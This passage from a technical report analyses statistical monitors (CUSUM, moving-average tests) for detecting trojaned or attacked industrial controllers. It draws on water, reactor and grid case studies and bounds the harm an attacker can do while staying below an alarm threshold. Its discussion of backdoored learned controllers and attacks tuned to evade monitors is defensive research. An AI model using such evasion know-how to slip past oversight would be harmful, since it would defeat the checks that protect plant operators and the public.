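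$$\text{miss probability} \ \le\ \Phi\!\left(\frac{h_m - \mu}{\sqrt{2\mu}}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the average sum of the $m$ scores after activation and $\Phi(x)$ the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The bound contains only $h_m$. The thresholds for shorter sums can cause false alarms but can't reduce the bound, so the best choice is to make them infinitely high and use the whole false alarm allowance to lower $h_m$. The test that remains is the finite moving average.

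This argument minimises an upper bound on the miss probability, and Do and colleagues say that they cannot prove the test optimal for the original criterion. Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, found an exact optimum for a related criterion, the average chance of an alarm within the deadline over activations that could begin at any moment while the monitor is running. Their statistic is a Shiryaev–Roberts sum that includes only the last $m$ possible starts:

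$$W_t = \sum_{k=t-m+1}^{t} e^{\,z_k + \dots + z_t}$$

The alarm threshold for $W_t$ varies with the latest $m-1$ scores, because waiting for another reading can be worthwhile when recent evidence is strong. Tajer and Heydari also prove that a constant threshold is nearly optimal in the worst case when false alarms are rare and the deadline is longer than about $\ln\gamma/I$. For one false alarm in 30 days at one reading a second, $\ln\gamma/I$ is about 30 readings for a shift of one standard deviation and 7 for a shift of two.

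### The water-network studies

Guépié and colleagues applied their test to monitoring a drinking-water network, using independent readings. Do and colleagues extended the method to a dynamic plant and tested it on a simulated network with a treatment plant, a pump, a reservoir, two groups of customers and two pressure sensors. The attacker steals 0.2 cubic metres of water per second from the reservoir, turns off the pump and forges sensor readings to hide the loss. A reading arrives every 100 seconds. The attack lasts eight readings, or 13.3 minutes, and any later alarm counts as a miss. The false alarm limit applies to periods of 24 readings, or 40 minutes.

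The pressure at the reservoir, expressed as a height of water, falls by 0.6 metres per reading, and each sensor has noise with a standard deviation of 1 metre. With the published parameters, the forgery cancels the fall at one sensor but not at the other. The monitor doesn't need the pressure at the start of the window, because it first subtracts any part of the readings that a constant pressure could produce. It then weights what remains of each reading by the deviation expected at that point in the attack, and adds up the results.

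Do and colleagues plot the error probabilities as curves, but the parameters are enough to calculate bounds for individual thresholds. In clean running the weighted sum has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5.7, and at the end of the attack its mean is 32.8. The results for two thresholds are:

| Threshold | False alarms | Miss probability |
|---|---|---|
| 17.88, an example from the paper | At most 2% in any 40 minutes | At most 0.5% |
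| 22.6 | About one in 30 days | At most 4% |

The first threshold could allow a false alarm every day or two, even though it looks strict. Simulations with a million runs agreed with the numerical method that Do and colleagues used for the curves. In these simulations, the finite moving average also had fewer misses than the window-limited CUSUM at the same false alarm probability.

Do, Fillatre and Nikiforov also simulated a larger network, with two treatment plants, two reservoirs, a tank, two pumps and four sensors, in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Sequential Test for Detecting Cyber-Physical Attacks*. They fed the residuals of a Kalman filter into four tests. At the same false alarm probability, the finite moving average test missed fewer attacks than the chi-squared test, the ordinary CUSUM and the window-limited CUSUM.

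These comparisons favour the finite moving average because the designer knew almost everything in advance: the plant model, the customers' demand, the size of the noise, the duration of the attack and the profile, meaning how the deviation develops from one reading to the next. Do and colleagues defend assuming a known profile with the example of a constant-speed pump, which the attacker can only turn on or off, so engineers can calculate the effect beforehand. A trojan that controls a valve has many more options.

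Both studies also examine what happens when these assumptions are wrong. An attack that lasts longer than expected makes no difference because the extra time falls after the deadline, but a shorter one causes more misses. In the small network, at the threshold of 17.88, an attack 10% weaker than expected raises the bound on the miss probability from 0.5% to 2%. A wrong duration or profile does not change the false alarm probability, but underestimating the sensor noise increases both false alarms and misses.

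In these studies the pump stops even though the controller has commanded it to run. If a trojaned controller commanded the stop, only the theft would appear in the residuals. The moving average would then have to use either the difference between the controller's commands and those of a reference policy, or closed-loop residuals.

### A deadline of ten readings

Suppose a monitor scores the gap between the command and the reference once a second. The readings are independent and Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 during clean operation. The alarm must come within ten readings of activation, and the chance of a false alarm on any day must not exceed 1 in 30.

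This is the same allowance as one false alarm in 30 days, so the alarm limit is again 4.94 standard deviations. For the sum of ten clean readings, one standard deviation is $\sqrt{10}$. A shift of $\delta$ raises the average sum by $10\,\delta$, so

$$\text{miss probability} \ \le\ \Phi\big(4.94 - \delta\sqrt{10}\big)$$

This gives $\Phi(1.78) \approx 96\%$ for a shift of one standard deviation and $\Phi(-1.38) \approx 8\%$ for a shift of two. The table compares these figures with those of two other tests that have one false alarm in 30 days. The CUSUM figures are approximate and assume that the sum is at zero when the trojan activates.

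| Test | Missed, shift of 1 | Missed, shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit on each reading | Over 99.9% | 98% |
| CUSUM designed for the true shift | 99% | About 12% |
| Finite moving average of ten readings | At most 96% | At most 8% |

The finite moving average does better than CUSUM, but the size of the shift matters far more than the choice of test. With a shift of one standard deviation, ten readings don't contain enough evidence to meet such a strict false alarm limit and still detect the shift reliably. Reducing misses to 10% would require an alarm threshold of 1.88 standard deviations of the moving sum, which the sum exceeds 3% of the time in clean running. With the original threshold, reducing misses to 1% would require a deadline of 53 readings.

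The test also depends on the window matching the length of the activation. If the shift of two standard deviations lasts only five readings, the ten-reading sum rises only as much as it would for a shift of one standard deviation lasting ten readings, and the miss probability goes back up to about 95%.

Correlated readings make a short deadline even harder to meet. If successive readings have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of a ten-reading sum is about seven times what it would be for independent readings. After the engineer raises the limit to match, the plain moving sum misses more than 99% of shifts of two standard deviations. Knowing the shift's profile helps, because whitening concentrates a sudden offset in the first reading. A test that weights the whitened readings accordingly misses at most 56% of these shifts.

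### When the duration is unknown

A defender doesn't know in advance how long an activation will last. Sokolov and colleagues therefore compared the tests on simulated Gaussian readings with a shift of one standard deviation that lasted 5 to 10 readings, each duration being equally likely. An alarm counted only if it came before the shift ended. They set the window of the window-limited CUSUM to the longest possible duration and the window of the finite moving average to the shortest. The table shows the chance of detection for the least favourable starting time.

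| Chance of a false alarm in 10 readings | CUSUM | Window-limited CUSUM | Finite moving average | Modified moving average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.2% | 74.4% | 72.9% | 76.7% |
| 1% | 36.6% | 39.5% | 38.4% | 41.8% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 17.3% | 15.6% | 16.7% |
| 0.01% | 3.1% | 6.4% | 5.1% | 5.6% |

The standard finite moving average cannot raise an alarm until its window is full. Sokolov and colleagues propose a modified version that starts immediately and uses adjusted thresholds for the first few readings. After that the two versions are identical, so the change makes no difference to a monitor that has been running for weeks.

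The window-limited CUSUM becomes the best of the four as false alarms get rarer, and in the last row it detects twice as many activations as ordinary CUSUM. Both moving averages detect more activations than either form of CUSUM at the shortest durations and fewer at the longest. The window-limited CUSUM did better with a window of 10 than with one of 5, while the reverse was true for the modified moving average.

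None of the tests would protect a plant against this shift. Even the last row allows a false alarm about every 28 hours at one reading a second, and the tests still miss at least 93% of activations. When activations last 7 to 15 readings and the chance of a false alarm in 15 readings is 0.01%, the tests detect only 12–16% of them.

### Repeated short activations

An attacker can also repeat a short activation many times, for instance to wear out a valve. If a CUSUM is designed for the true shift, its statistic falls as much per reading between bursts as it rises during them. If the bursts fill less than half the time, the evidence from one burst is usually gone before the next begins.

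The monitor gets a new chance to detect the trojan with every burst. Tajer and Heydari model this case, counting an alarm within the deadline of any one of several activations as a success. In the ten-reading example, the chance of missing both of two independent bursts of two standard deviations is below 1%. With bursts of one standard deviation, the bound guarantees an even chance of detection only after 18 bursts, each of which may do damage.

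A test with a longer memory can combine the evidence from several bursts. Suppose a trojan shifts the valve by two standard deviations for three seconds every minute. The table gives the approximate average detection delay for four CUSUMs that sample the residual once a second. Their thresholds come from the $e^h$ bound for one false alarm in 30 days.

| What the CUSUM adds up | Average delay |
|---|---|
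| Scores for a lasting shift of 2 standard deviations | Over 2 hours |
| Scores for a lasting shift of 0.1, the average over each minute | 49 minutes |
| Scores for readings of which 5% have a shift of 2 | 13 minutes |
| Scores for whole minutes, each either suspicious or normal | 10 minutes |

The third test uses the log-likelihood ratio for a mixture of shifted and normal readings:

$$z_t = \ln\big(0.95 + 0.05\,e^{\,2x_t - 2}\big)$$

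A normal reading then lowers the sum by at most 0.05, so the evidence from a burst stays in the sum much longer. The fourth test marks a minute as suspicious if any three successive readings average more than 1.73 standard deviations. This happens in at most 8% of clean minutes and at least 68% of minutes with a burst. A suspicious minute adds $\ln(0.68/0.08) \approx 2.1$ to the sum, and a normal one subtracts about 1.1.

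The CUSUM designed for a shift of 0.1 has a longer memory, but it works only if the reference's lasting errors stay below 0.05 standard deviations. For a reference with a typical error of 5 valve points, this limit is a quarter of a point, so small changes in load would soon set off false alarms. The test is also slow to react to a single strong activation. Ten readings with a shift of two standard deviations add only about 2 to its sum, far below the threshold of 14.8.

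The owner can run a short-memory and a long-memory test side by side and divide the false alarm allowance between them. In the ten-reading example with a shift of two standard deviations, giving half the allowance to the second test raises the bound on the miss probability from 8% to 11%.

The attacker can respond by spacing the bursts further apart. With one burst every three minutes, the sum in the whole-minute test tends to fall back to zero between bursts, just as the ordinary CUSUM did with one burst a minute. Longer blocks or smaller deductions for normal minutes would preserve the evidence, but the sum would then rise more slowly, so the attacker could carry out more bursts before the alarm.

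## From trigger to damage: whether the alarm leaves time to act

The ten-reading deadline in the last section was an assumption. In a real plant the deadline depends on how fast the process comes to harm and on everything that has to happen after the alarm. With the response time split into its three parts, the condition for an alarm to come in time becomes

$$(T-\nu) + t_{\text{confirm}} + t_{\text{switch}} + t_{\text{recover}} < D$$

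with the detection delay $T-\nu$, the time to damage $D$ and the other terms all in seconds. Confirmation covers any wait for a further reading or for an operator's judgement. Switching lasts until another controller or a protective device has taken over, and recovery until the plant has stopped moving towards damage. At the water tank, the 40 seconds allowed for the response might consist of 10 for one more reading, 10 for the switch and 20 for the valve to turn back.

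A better statistical test shortens only the detection delay. Cutting that delay from 30 seconds to 15 can prevent damage to the tank if the rest of the response is automatic, but it makes almost no difference if an operator needs ten minutes to confirm the alarm.

### Process safety time

Safety engineers already work with a time limit of this kind. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, defines process safety time as the time from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event if the safety system does not act. The activation of a trojan is a failure of the control system, so its process safety time is the time to damage $D$. The related standard IEC 61508 has the same definition, and EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* adds that the safety system should be fast enough under worst-case conditions. For the tank, the worst case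 is a night when nobody draws water, and a fully open valve then fills the last metre in 100 seconds instead of 200.

Part of the process safety time is already gone when a conventional safety system reacts. Ed Marszal, a member of the IEC 61511 committee, gives an example in a podcast from the safety consultancy Kenexis. A coolant pump fails, but the coolant keeps moving for a while, the reactor takes time to heat up, and the metal sleeve around the temperature probe takes longer still. Minutes may pass before the reading reaches the trip point, the value at which the safety system acts. In January 2025 Marszal said that the committee planned to base its response-time requirement on a new term, "maximum equipment response time", which starts the clock at the trip point. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from a refining-industry magazine, expresses the same relationship as a sum:

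$$\text{process safety time} = \text{time to trip} + \text{available response time}$$

A sequential test can shorten the time to trip. Suppose an independent level switch at the tank trips at 3.8 metres. If a trojan opens the valve fully by day, the switch trips after 160 seconds, leaving 40 seconds. A CUSUM on the commands, designed for a 5-point shift with a reference error of 5 points, rises by 9.5 with each reading and passes its threshold of 12.5 on the second reading. It raises the alarm within 20 seconds, leaving 180 seconds.

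For an overflow, though, 40 seconds is enough. According to Marszal's figures, a modern sensor and the safety system's logic each take 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, and a valve closes at about one inch of diameter per second. The tank's inlet would need a 12-inch valve, so the whole response takes about 13 seconds. In the worst case, with no demand, the level takes 20 seconds to rise from the switch to the rim.

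This design fails a common rule of thumb that the response should take no more than half the available time. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, calls the rule somewhat arbitrary. The rule amounts to assuming that the equipment slows down by 7% a year for ten years, whereas Dearden suggests 2% a year for a valve that handles clean fluids. At 2%, the response time would grow from 13 seconds to 16 in ten years, which is still within the available time.

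### Past saving before any limit is crossed

A tank stops filling soon after the valve closes, but a chemical reaction may continue after the controller has corrected its commands. If $\theta$ is the reactor's temperature and $\theta_c$ the coolant's, then

$$C\,\frac{d\theta}{dt} = q(\theta) - k\,(\theta - \theta_c)$$

where $C$ is the heat capacity of the contents, $q$ the heat that the reaction produces and $k$ the strength of the cooling at full power. The heat production grows roughly exponentially with temperature, while the cooling grows only in proportion to the temperature difference. Above some temperature, even full cooling cannot keep up. That temperature may lie well below the limit at which the safety system trips.

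In November 2024, a reactor exploded at a caramel-colouring factory in Louisville, Kentucky, killing two people. The cause was a jammed valve, not an attack. *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026), the investigation report of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), gives the timeline.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:39 pm | The vent valve fails closed and the pressure passes its set point of 12 psi |
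| 2:47–2:48 | The temperature passes its set point, and the control system stops the steam and starts the cooling |
| 2:52 | The reactor's icon on the control screen turns red |
| 2:54 | The emergency relief valve opens |
| 2:55 | The pressure passes the safe limit of 75 psi |
| 2:56 | The temperature passes the safe limit of 355°F (179°C) |
| 2:57:41 | The reactor bursts, after a peak reading of 237 psi |

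The cooling began seven minutes before the pressure crossed its limit but did not stop the reaction. In closed-vessel laboratory tests of the same ingredients, the most violent reaction started at 243°F, below the normal set point of 300°F. The factory had not sized the cooling or the relief valve for that reaction, and according to the CSB, the relief system would have had to be four times larger.

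An alarm at the pressure limit left the staff less than three minutes to act. A test that compared the pressure with its predicted value could have shown the fault soon after 2:40, when the control system commanded the vent valve to open fully and the pressure kept rising. The staff would then have had about 17 minutes to stop the steam and leave the building. It is uncertain whether stopping the steam seven minutes earlier would have prevented the explosion, but an evacuation would have saved lives.

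A trojaned controller could create the same danger by keeping the vent shut and the steam on. Detecting that would require a clean reference.

Other reactors leave less time. At T2 Laboratories in Florida, a reactor exploded about ten minutes after operators reported a cooling problem. The CSB found that a second, unwanted reaction began above 390°F, slightly higher than the normal production temperature.

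### The Tennessee Eastman experiments

Some chemical reactors take most of a day to reach their limits. In *Attacks Against Process Control Systems*, Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues (2011) simulated attacks on a simplified version of the Tennessee Eastman process, a model plant that control researchers often use for tests. Two gases react in a 122-cubic-metre vessel to form a liquid. Four PI control loops run the plant, and the pressure is normally 2,700 kilopascals (kPa). The vessel may explode above 3,000 kPa, but the plant runs most cheaply close to that limit. The attacker forges sensor readings, and the controllers themselves contain no trojan.

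The most dangerous attack made the pressure sensor report its lowest possible value. The controller closed the purge valve to raise the pressure, and the real pressure passed the 3,000 kPa limit after about 20 hours. Forging readings of the production rate or the gas composition never pushed the pressure past the limit, and neither did blocking a sensor's signal for 20 hours.

Cárdenas and colleagues detected forged readings by predicting each reading with a linear model of the plant and running a nonparametric CUSUM on the absolute residual. For the pressure, the drift allowance was 4.1 and the threshold was 10,000. When the sensor reported half the true pressure, each reading added about 1,350 to the sum, so eight readings were enough to trigger an alarm.

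In that test, the alarm came at hour 10.7 of the simulation. Without a response, the pressure reached 3,000 kPa at hour 23.2, so the alarm left 12.5 hours to act. If the attack began at hour 10, as others in the paper did, detection took about 40 minutes. At half the threshold, detection took an average of 0.3 hours for a sensor reading 50% too low and 1.8 hours for one reading 10% too low.

After the alarm, the system gave the controller the model's prediction instead of the sensor reading, which kept the pressure safe in every attack the detector caught. There were no false alarms in 1,000 clean 40-hour runs, or 4.6 simulated years. By the same reasoning as for SCADMAN's clean week, the detector's true rate of false alarms could still be as high as one every 18 months.

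Cárdenas and colleagues also measured the effect of false alarms. They cut the thresholds to a tenth of their original values, which produced between 53 and 106 false alarms per sensor, and let the system respond to each. The highest pressure rose only from 2,757 to 2,794 kPa. They concluded that a human could take a couple of hours to respond.

This response would not stop a trojan, because the controller would issue harmful commands even with accurate readings. The detector would also miss the trojan, as would any detector based on open-loop prediction. The time scale of the most dangerous attack is more useful, because the harm came through the purge valve, which a trojan could close directly. It might do so faster than the PI controller did, so 20 hours is an optimistic estimate for a trojan.

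*A Formal Approach to Physics-Based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems (Extended Version)* (2019) describes an attack that can make the modelled system unsafe early on but triggers the alarm only after the attack is over. In *An Integrated Cyber-Physical Risk Assessment Framework for Worst-Case Attacks* (2023), a modelled industrial system fails more often as its detector becomes less sensitive, but a more sensitive detector does not necessarily protect the system.

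### From one second to several months

The fastest damage at a water utility comes from pressure surges. A valve that stops a moving column of water raises the pressure by up to

$$\Delta p = \rho\,c\,\Delta v$$

where $\rho$ is the density of water, $c$ the speed of a pressure wave in the pipe (about 1,200 metres a second in steel) and $\Delta v$ the loss of speed. Water enters the tank at about 1.4 metres a second, so an instant closure would add about 17 bar. The full surge develops if the valve closes before the pressure wave has travelled to the far end of the pipe and back, which takes one second in a 600-metre pipe. No alarm can help in that time. A valve that takes 12 seconds to close limits the surge to about 1.4 bar, whatever the controller commands.

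Power grids can also collapse within seconds. In the blackout of Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, generators totalling 2.2 gigawatts disconnected between 12:32:57 and 12:33:17, according to a timeline from EPRI (2025), a US electricity research institute. By 12:33:21 the frequency had fallen from its normal 50 hertz to 48, and the power lines to France were disconnecting. Digital Substation reports that the whole cascade took about 90 seconds. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from the association of European grid operators (ENTSO-E), attributes the collapse to oscillations, gaps in voltage control and several other factors.

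A sequential test could keep up with such an event if it took readings often enough. At 50 readings a second, limiting false alarms to one in 30 days requires a threshold of 18.7. A shift of one standard deviation then takes about 0.75 seconds to detect, if the noise is independent between readings. Responding takes longer. Researchers at the German university FAU (2025) point out that, under European rules, the grid's primary frequency control has two seconds to start and up to 30 to deploy fully, and that the frequency fell too steeply for it to succeed. Enlit reports that automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers to save the rest of the grid, started at 12:33:19 and could not prevent the collapse either.

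Equipment wear is at the other extreme. Suppose the tank's valve lasts a million strokes, and a trojan reverses it at every reading, once every ten seconds, while holding the level at 3 metres. The valve fails after 116 days, and no measurement crosses a limit.

| Process | Time to damage | Can a sequential test act in time? | Can a hard limit or interlock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure surge, 600-metre pipe | 1 second | No | No, but a slow valve prevents the surge |
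| Grid collapse, Spain and Portugal | 24 seconds to reach 48 hertz | It can detect the event, but the response may be too slow | It acted, but did not prevent the collapse |
| Tank overflow | 100 to 200 seconds | Yes, with an automatic response | Yes |
| T2 reactor | About 10 minutes | Only if cooling or relief is still adequate | Only if it trips early enough |
| Louisville reactor | 18 minutes | In time to evacuate, perhaps to prevent the explosion | The pressure limit left under 3 minutes |
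| Tennessee Eastman reactor, simulated | About 20 hours | Yes, even with an operator | Yes, with its own pressure sensor |
| Valve wear | 116 days | Yes | No, because nothing crosses a limit |

Sequential tests are most useful for slow damage that occurs while the process stays within its limits, and for reactors that can no longer be saved by the time they reach a limit. For a simple overflow, an independent level switch provides most of the protection at far less cost.

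### Choosing the response

Alerting an operator disrupts the plant least if the alarm is false, but it is also the slowest response to a real attack. The alarm also needs to come with a clear instruction. At Louisville, control room staff could see that the pressure and temperature were abnormal, and site procedures required evacuation once the reactor exceeded its safe limits, but they stayed to look for the cause. The CSB attributes this to inadequate training. Even when an attack is confirmed, engineers weigh the likely damage against the cost of stopping the plant and sometimes keep it running, as *A Formal Approach to Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2016) notes.

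**Limiting the rate of change** works without an alarm. A device between the controller and the valve could let the opening change by at most 1 point per reading. During the day, a trojan would then need about 440 seconds to overflow the tank, up from 200. The monitor should score the commands that reach this device rather than the valve's position, because the limit turns a sudden jump in position into a slow ramp.

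The limit also hampers normal operation. If firefighters open hydrants and demand jumps from 20 to 80 litres a second, a clean controller needs ten minutes to catch up, and the level drops by 1.8 metres. A limit strict enough to give an operator ten minutes to act, about 0.4 points per reading, would let the tank run dry. Imposing the limit only after an alarm is also risky because it could hold the valve in the harmful position.

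**Handing over to a fallback controller** is the basis of the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It combines a complex controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple one that engineers have verified, and a decision module that switches between them. The module hands over while the plant is still in the recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can keep it safe.

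For the tank, the worst case sets the upper edge of this region. With the valve fully open and no demand, the level rises by 1 centimetre a second. The next check may be 10 seconds away, and switching and recovery take another 30, so the level could rise by 40 centimetres. The decision module must therefore hand over at 3.6 metres. This rule doesn't need a reference policy, statistics or any assumption about the trojan. But it lets a trojan do anything that keeps the level inside the region, including wearing out the valve. A CUSUM on the commands can detect that behaviour and trigger the same handover.

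A safe handover has several conditions:

- The plant must still be in the recovery region when the fallback's commands take effect, not just when the alarm is raised.
- The fallback must replace every command, whereas BehaviorGuard lets half the harmful ones through.
- The fallback needs sensors that the attacker has not forged, or it will respond to the same false demand reading as the trojan.
- The learned controller should not regain control automatically, because the trojan is still in it.

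The fallback must also start from the right valve opening. A PI controller's running total usually follows the valve position, so the fallback would start from the opening the trojan set. For example, suppose a gently tuned PI controller closes the valve by 30 percentage points per metre of error, and its running total adds the same amount again after 15 minutes of constant error. If it takes over with the valve fully open and the level 20 centimetres too high, it starts at 100% and closes the valve so slowly that the tank overflows about four minutes later. If it starts instead from the opening before activation, its first command is 44% and the level begins to fall. The CUSUM's estimate of the activation step can supply that opening.

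After a false alarm, the plant loses the learned controller's savings until someone clears the controller to run again. With one false alarm a month and an eight-hour inspection each time, that comes to about 1% of the savings.

*Plan2Cleanse* offers an alternative to a fixed fallback. When another participant's move resembles a trigger that an earlier search has found, the software simulates possible responses and replaces the policy's command with the best one. In a simulated humanoid race, this raised the trojaned policy's win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 47.0% for a clean policy. In a simulated radio network, it restored the data rate to more than 95% of the clean level. Each intervention took 26 milliseconds in the radio network and about 2,000 simulation steps in the humanoid race. Either would fit between two of the tank's readings if the simulator ran at a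 thousand steps a second. But the method needs a trustworthy simulator of the plant, and it does not intervene if the search missed the trigger.

**Tripping the plant** means shutting it down, usually through an interlock, a fixed rule that overrides the controller when a measurement crosses a limit. A trip is the most expensive response to a false alarm. In a UK refinery project that PTQ describes, the loss of steam from a single facility could have set off a cascade of safety shutdowns elsewhere on the site. A trip also does not always make a plant safe. For example, the Louisville reactor already contained all its ingredients, so there was no feed to cut off.

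The responses should have different thresholds because their consequences differ so much. At the tank, a first threshold of 8 would detect a shift of one standard deviation 90 seconds earlier than the threshold of 12.5. It could cause a false alarm every eight hours by the $e^h$ bound, or every two days by the sharper approximation. That rate is acceptable for starting the fallback in the background, but not for handing control to it. A trip is best left to interlocks with their own sensors and fixed limits.

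### The tank with an automatic handover and with an operator

In the following comparison, a trojan opens the valve fully when the level is 3 metres. The monitor is the same CUSUM as before, and the operator needs ten minutes to assess the alarm and take over.

| | Automatic handover | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Confirmation and switching | 20 seconds | 600 seconds |
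| Recovery | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Total | 60 seconds | 640 seconds |
| By day, overflow after 200 seconds | Level peaks at 3.30 metres | 22 cubic metres spill |
| At night, overflow after 125 seconds | Level peaks at 3.48 metres | 41 cubic metres spill |

The automatic handover has 140 seconds to spare by day and 65 at night. Correlated errors in the reference could use up that margin. If successive readings have a correlation of 0.9 and the engineer multiplies the threshold by 19 to compensate, the alarm takes 250 seconds (25 readings) and comes after the overflow. A fixed limit on the whitened residuals avoids this delay, because the valve's jump is ten times the reference's typical error.

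No improvement in detection can save the tank if only the operator protects it, but the level switch at 3.8 metres can give the operator enough time to act. By day, the switch trips after 160 seconds and closes the inlet while the town continues to draw water from the tank. About 1.6 metres of water remain when the operator takes over at 620 seconds.

Weaker commands also give the operator more time. If the trojan opens the valve 10 points too far, the alarm takes 90 seconds to sound and the tank takes 1,000 seconds to overflow. At 5 points, the alarm takes about 250 seconds and the overflow about 2,000. The operator can prevent an overflow without the level switch if the extra opening is at most about 14 points. Below 2.5 points, half the CUSUM's designed shift, the alarm may never sound, even though an extra 2.5 points would fill the tank in little more than an hour.

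## How much harm remains possible below the alarm threshold

A trojan that opens the tank's valve 2 points too far could cause an overflow before the alarm sounds. Trials using only trojans that open the valve fully would not reveal this, even if the monitor detected every one. An attacker who knows the threshold can always keep an attack below it, and the monitor by definition detects none of these attacks.

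Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, measure how much an undetected attacker can achieve, which gives defenders an upper limit on hidden harm. They assume that the attacker knows the plant model, the test and the threshold, and adapts whenever the defender changes the threshold. They plot the largest deviation that can go undetected per unit of time, such as metres of water level per second, against the mean time between false alarms. Lowering the threshold reduces this deviation but causes more false alarms. If two detectors raise false alarms equally often, the better one permits the smaller deviation.

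### The limit at the tank

For a CUSUM on the valve residual, this limit follows from Page's recursion. The running sum is never smaller than the total of its latest $n$ increments. As long as no alarm sounds, the residuals $e_i$ over any $n$ readings must therefore satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i \ \le\ c\,n + H$$

where $c$ is the drift allowance and $H$ the threshold, both in valve points. The tank's monitor, designed for a 5-point shift with a reference error of 5 points, has $c = 2.5$ and $H = 62.5$. One extra point of opening for one reading raises the level by 1 millimetre. Leaving aside the reference's own errors, an undetected trojan therefore needs at least 375 readings, or about an hour, to fill the last metre.

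That hour is based on a reference that only matches the inflow to the demand. Suppose the reference also closes the valve by 30 points for each metre that the level is too high. A trojan that keeps the same opening then produces a growing residual as the water rises. To stay undetected in the long run, the trojan can hold the level no more than about 8 centimetres above the target. The one-off allowance $H$ raises the highest possible peak to about 15 centimetres, so the tank can't overflow without an alarm.

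The table compares this CUSUM with a fixed limit on each reading that also gives one false alarm in 30 days.

| Test on the valve residual | Average excess opening it permits | Shortest time to overflow if the reference ignores the level | Highest lasting rise if the reference reacts to the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit on each reading | 22 points | 7.5 minutes | 75 cm |
| CUSUM designed for 5 points | 2.5 points | 1 hour | 8 cm |

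### The water-testbed experiments

Urbina and colleagues measured the limits on undetected harm in a room-sized water-treatment plant. One stage keeps the water's pH near 7 by switching an acid pump on when the pH rises above 7.05 and off when it falls below 6.95. If the pH falls below 5, the acid damages the filter membranes, pipes and sensor probes. The researchers predicted the pH with a simple linear model and applied both a single-reading test and a nonparametric CUSUM to the residual, each with a false alarm probability of 1%.

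The first attacks were not designed to avoid detection. Both tests detected forged high-pH readings. When the pump kept running after commands to stop but reported that it had stopped, only the CUSUM raised an alarm. The CUSUM also easily detected several random attacks, so a conventional evaluation would have given it a perfect score.

The results changed when the attacks were tailored to stay below the CUSUM's threshold. With a linear model, the pH could fall below 5 in less than three minutes. With the most detailed nonlinear model, this took more than five minutes. The paper is inconsistent about a smaller nonlinear model. One passage groups it with the linear model, but another says it kept the pH above 5 for four minutes. No model could keep the pH above 5 indefinitely. At best, false alarms in this comparison came about every two minutes, and a threshold high enough to make them tolerable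 to operators would permit larger deviations.

In another stage, the controller closes a tank's inlet when the level reading reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres. Forged readings therefore cause a spill once they are 0.3 metres too low. Urbina and colleagues tried 20 undetected attacks, which lasted 40 minutes on average. With the single-reading test, only very low thresholds prevented a spill, and these caused many false alarms. The CUSUM test prevented a spill at a threshold that caused one false alarm in 170 minutes.

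The false alarm rate is described as tolerable, but it amounts to about 250 false alarms in 30 days. The estimate also comes from eight hours of clean operation, in which only about three false alarms would be expected at that rate.

In recorded data from a large US water utility with more than 100 controllers, the CUSUM again left less room for undetected deviations than the single-reading test. Using a closely correlated signal to help predict another reduced that room further, as long as the attacker controlled only one of the two.

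None of these experiments involved a compromised controller. Urbina and colleagues include that case in their diagram of possible attacks but tested only false sensor readings and actuators that did not follow their commands. The difference matters because a trojan in the controller leaves the standard physics-based residual unchanged, so a detector that uses only that residual puts no limit on the harm.

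The same caution applies to their simulation of frequency control in a power grid, where an attacker manipulated the actuators. With PI control, the integral term gradually cancelled the undetected deviation, while purely proportional control left a lasting error. A trojaned controller offers no such protection, because the attacker has corrupted the component that contains the integral term. In the tank case, the trusted reference provided the restoring effect.

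### Comparing CUSUM with a chi-squared test

Murguia and Ruths (2017) derive the corresponding limits mathematically in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems). They compare two tests on $g_t$, which is again the normalised squared residual of a Kalman filter. The chi-squared test applies a threshold $\alpha$ to each value of $g_t$, and the CUSUM test adds up $g_t - b$.

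They calculate how far an undetected attacker can push the filter's estimate away from the true state of the plant. In the long run, the upper bound is proportional to $\sqrt{\alpha}$ for the chi-squared test and to $\sqrt{b}$ for the CUSUM, with the same constant in both cases, so that

$$\frac{\text{bound with chi-squared}}{\text{bound with CUSUM}} = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{b}}$$

The CUSUM's threshold does not appear in this ratio. A high threshold allows one large deviation at the start of the attack, but that deviation's effect fades. After that, the average $g_t$ cannot stay above $b$ without causing an alarm.

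Murguia and Ruths state that, for two sensors and false alarm rates between 1% and 10%, the chi-squared test permits at least twice the deviation that CUSUM does, but their formula gives a ratio of 1.5 to 2.1. In their simulated chemical reactor, where they chose a larger $b$, the ratio was 1.28. The ratio grows as false alarms become rarer, because $\alpha$ has to rise while $b$ can stay the same. For the tank, where $\alpha$ is 21.3 and $b$ is 1.85, it is 3.4.

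The bounds require a linear plant that has Gaussian noise and returns to equilibrium by itself after a disturbance. A tank does not return to equilibrium by itself, because extra water stays in it until something removes it. The estimation error for a tank can therefore keep growing, and the ratio describes how fast it grows. The analysis assumes an attacker who can forge every sensor reading and knows everything about the detector, including the current value of the CUSUM. The ratio compares two upper bounds on the estimation error and does not measure physical damage.

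### The price of very rare false alarms

For a shift of fixed size, allowing fewer false alarms delays detection only slightly. Reducing them from one in 30 days to one in ten years adds about ten readings to the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation. The stricter limit hampers detection much more if the attacker knows it and chooses a weaker effect to match.

Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, analyse this case with two exact formulas for a continuously observed signal. If the mean shifts by $\mu$ and the CUSUM's threshold is $h$, then

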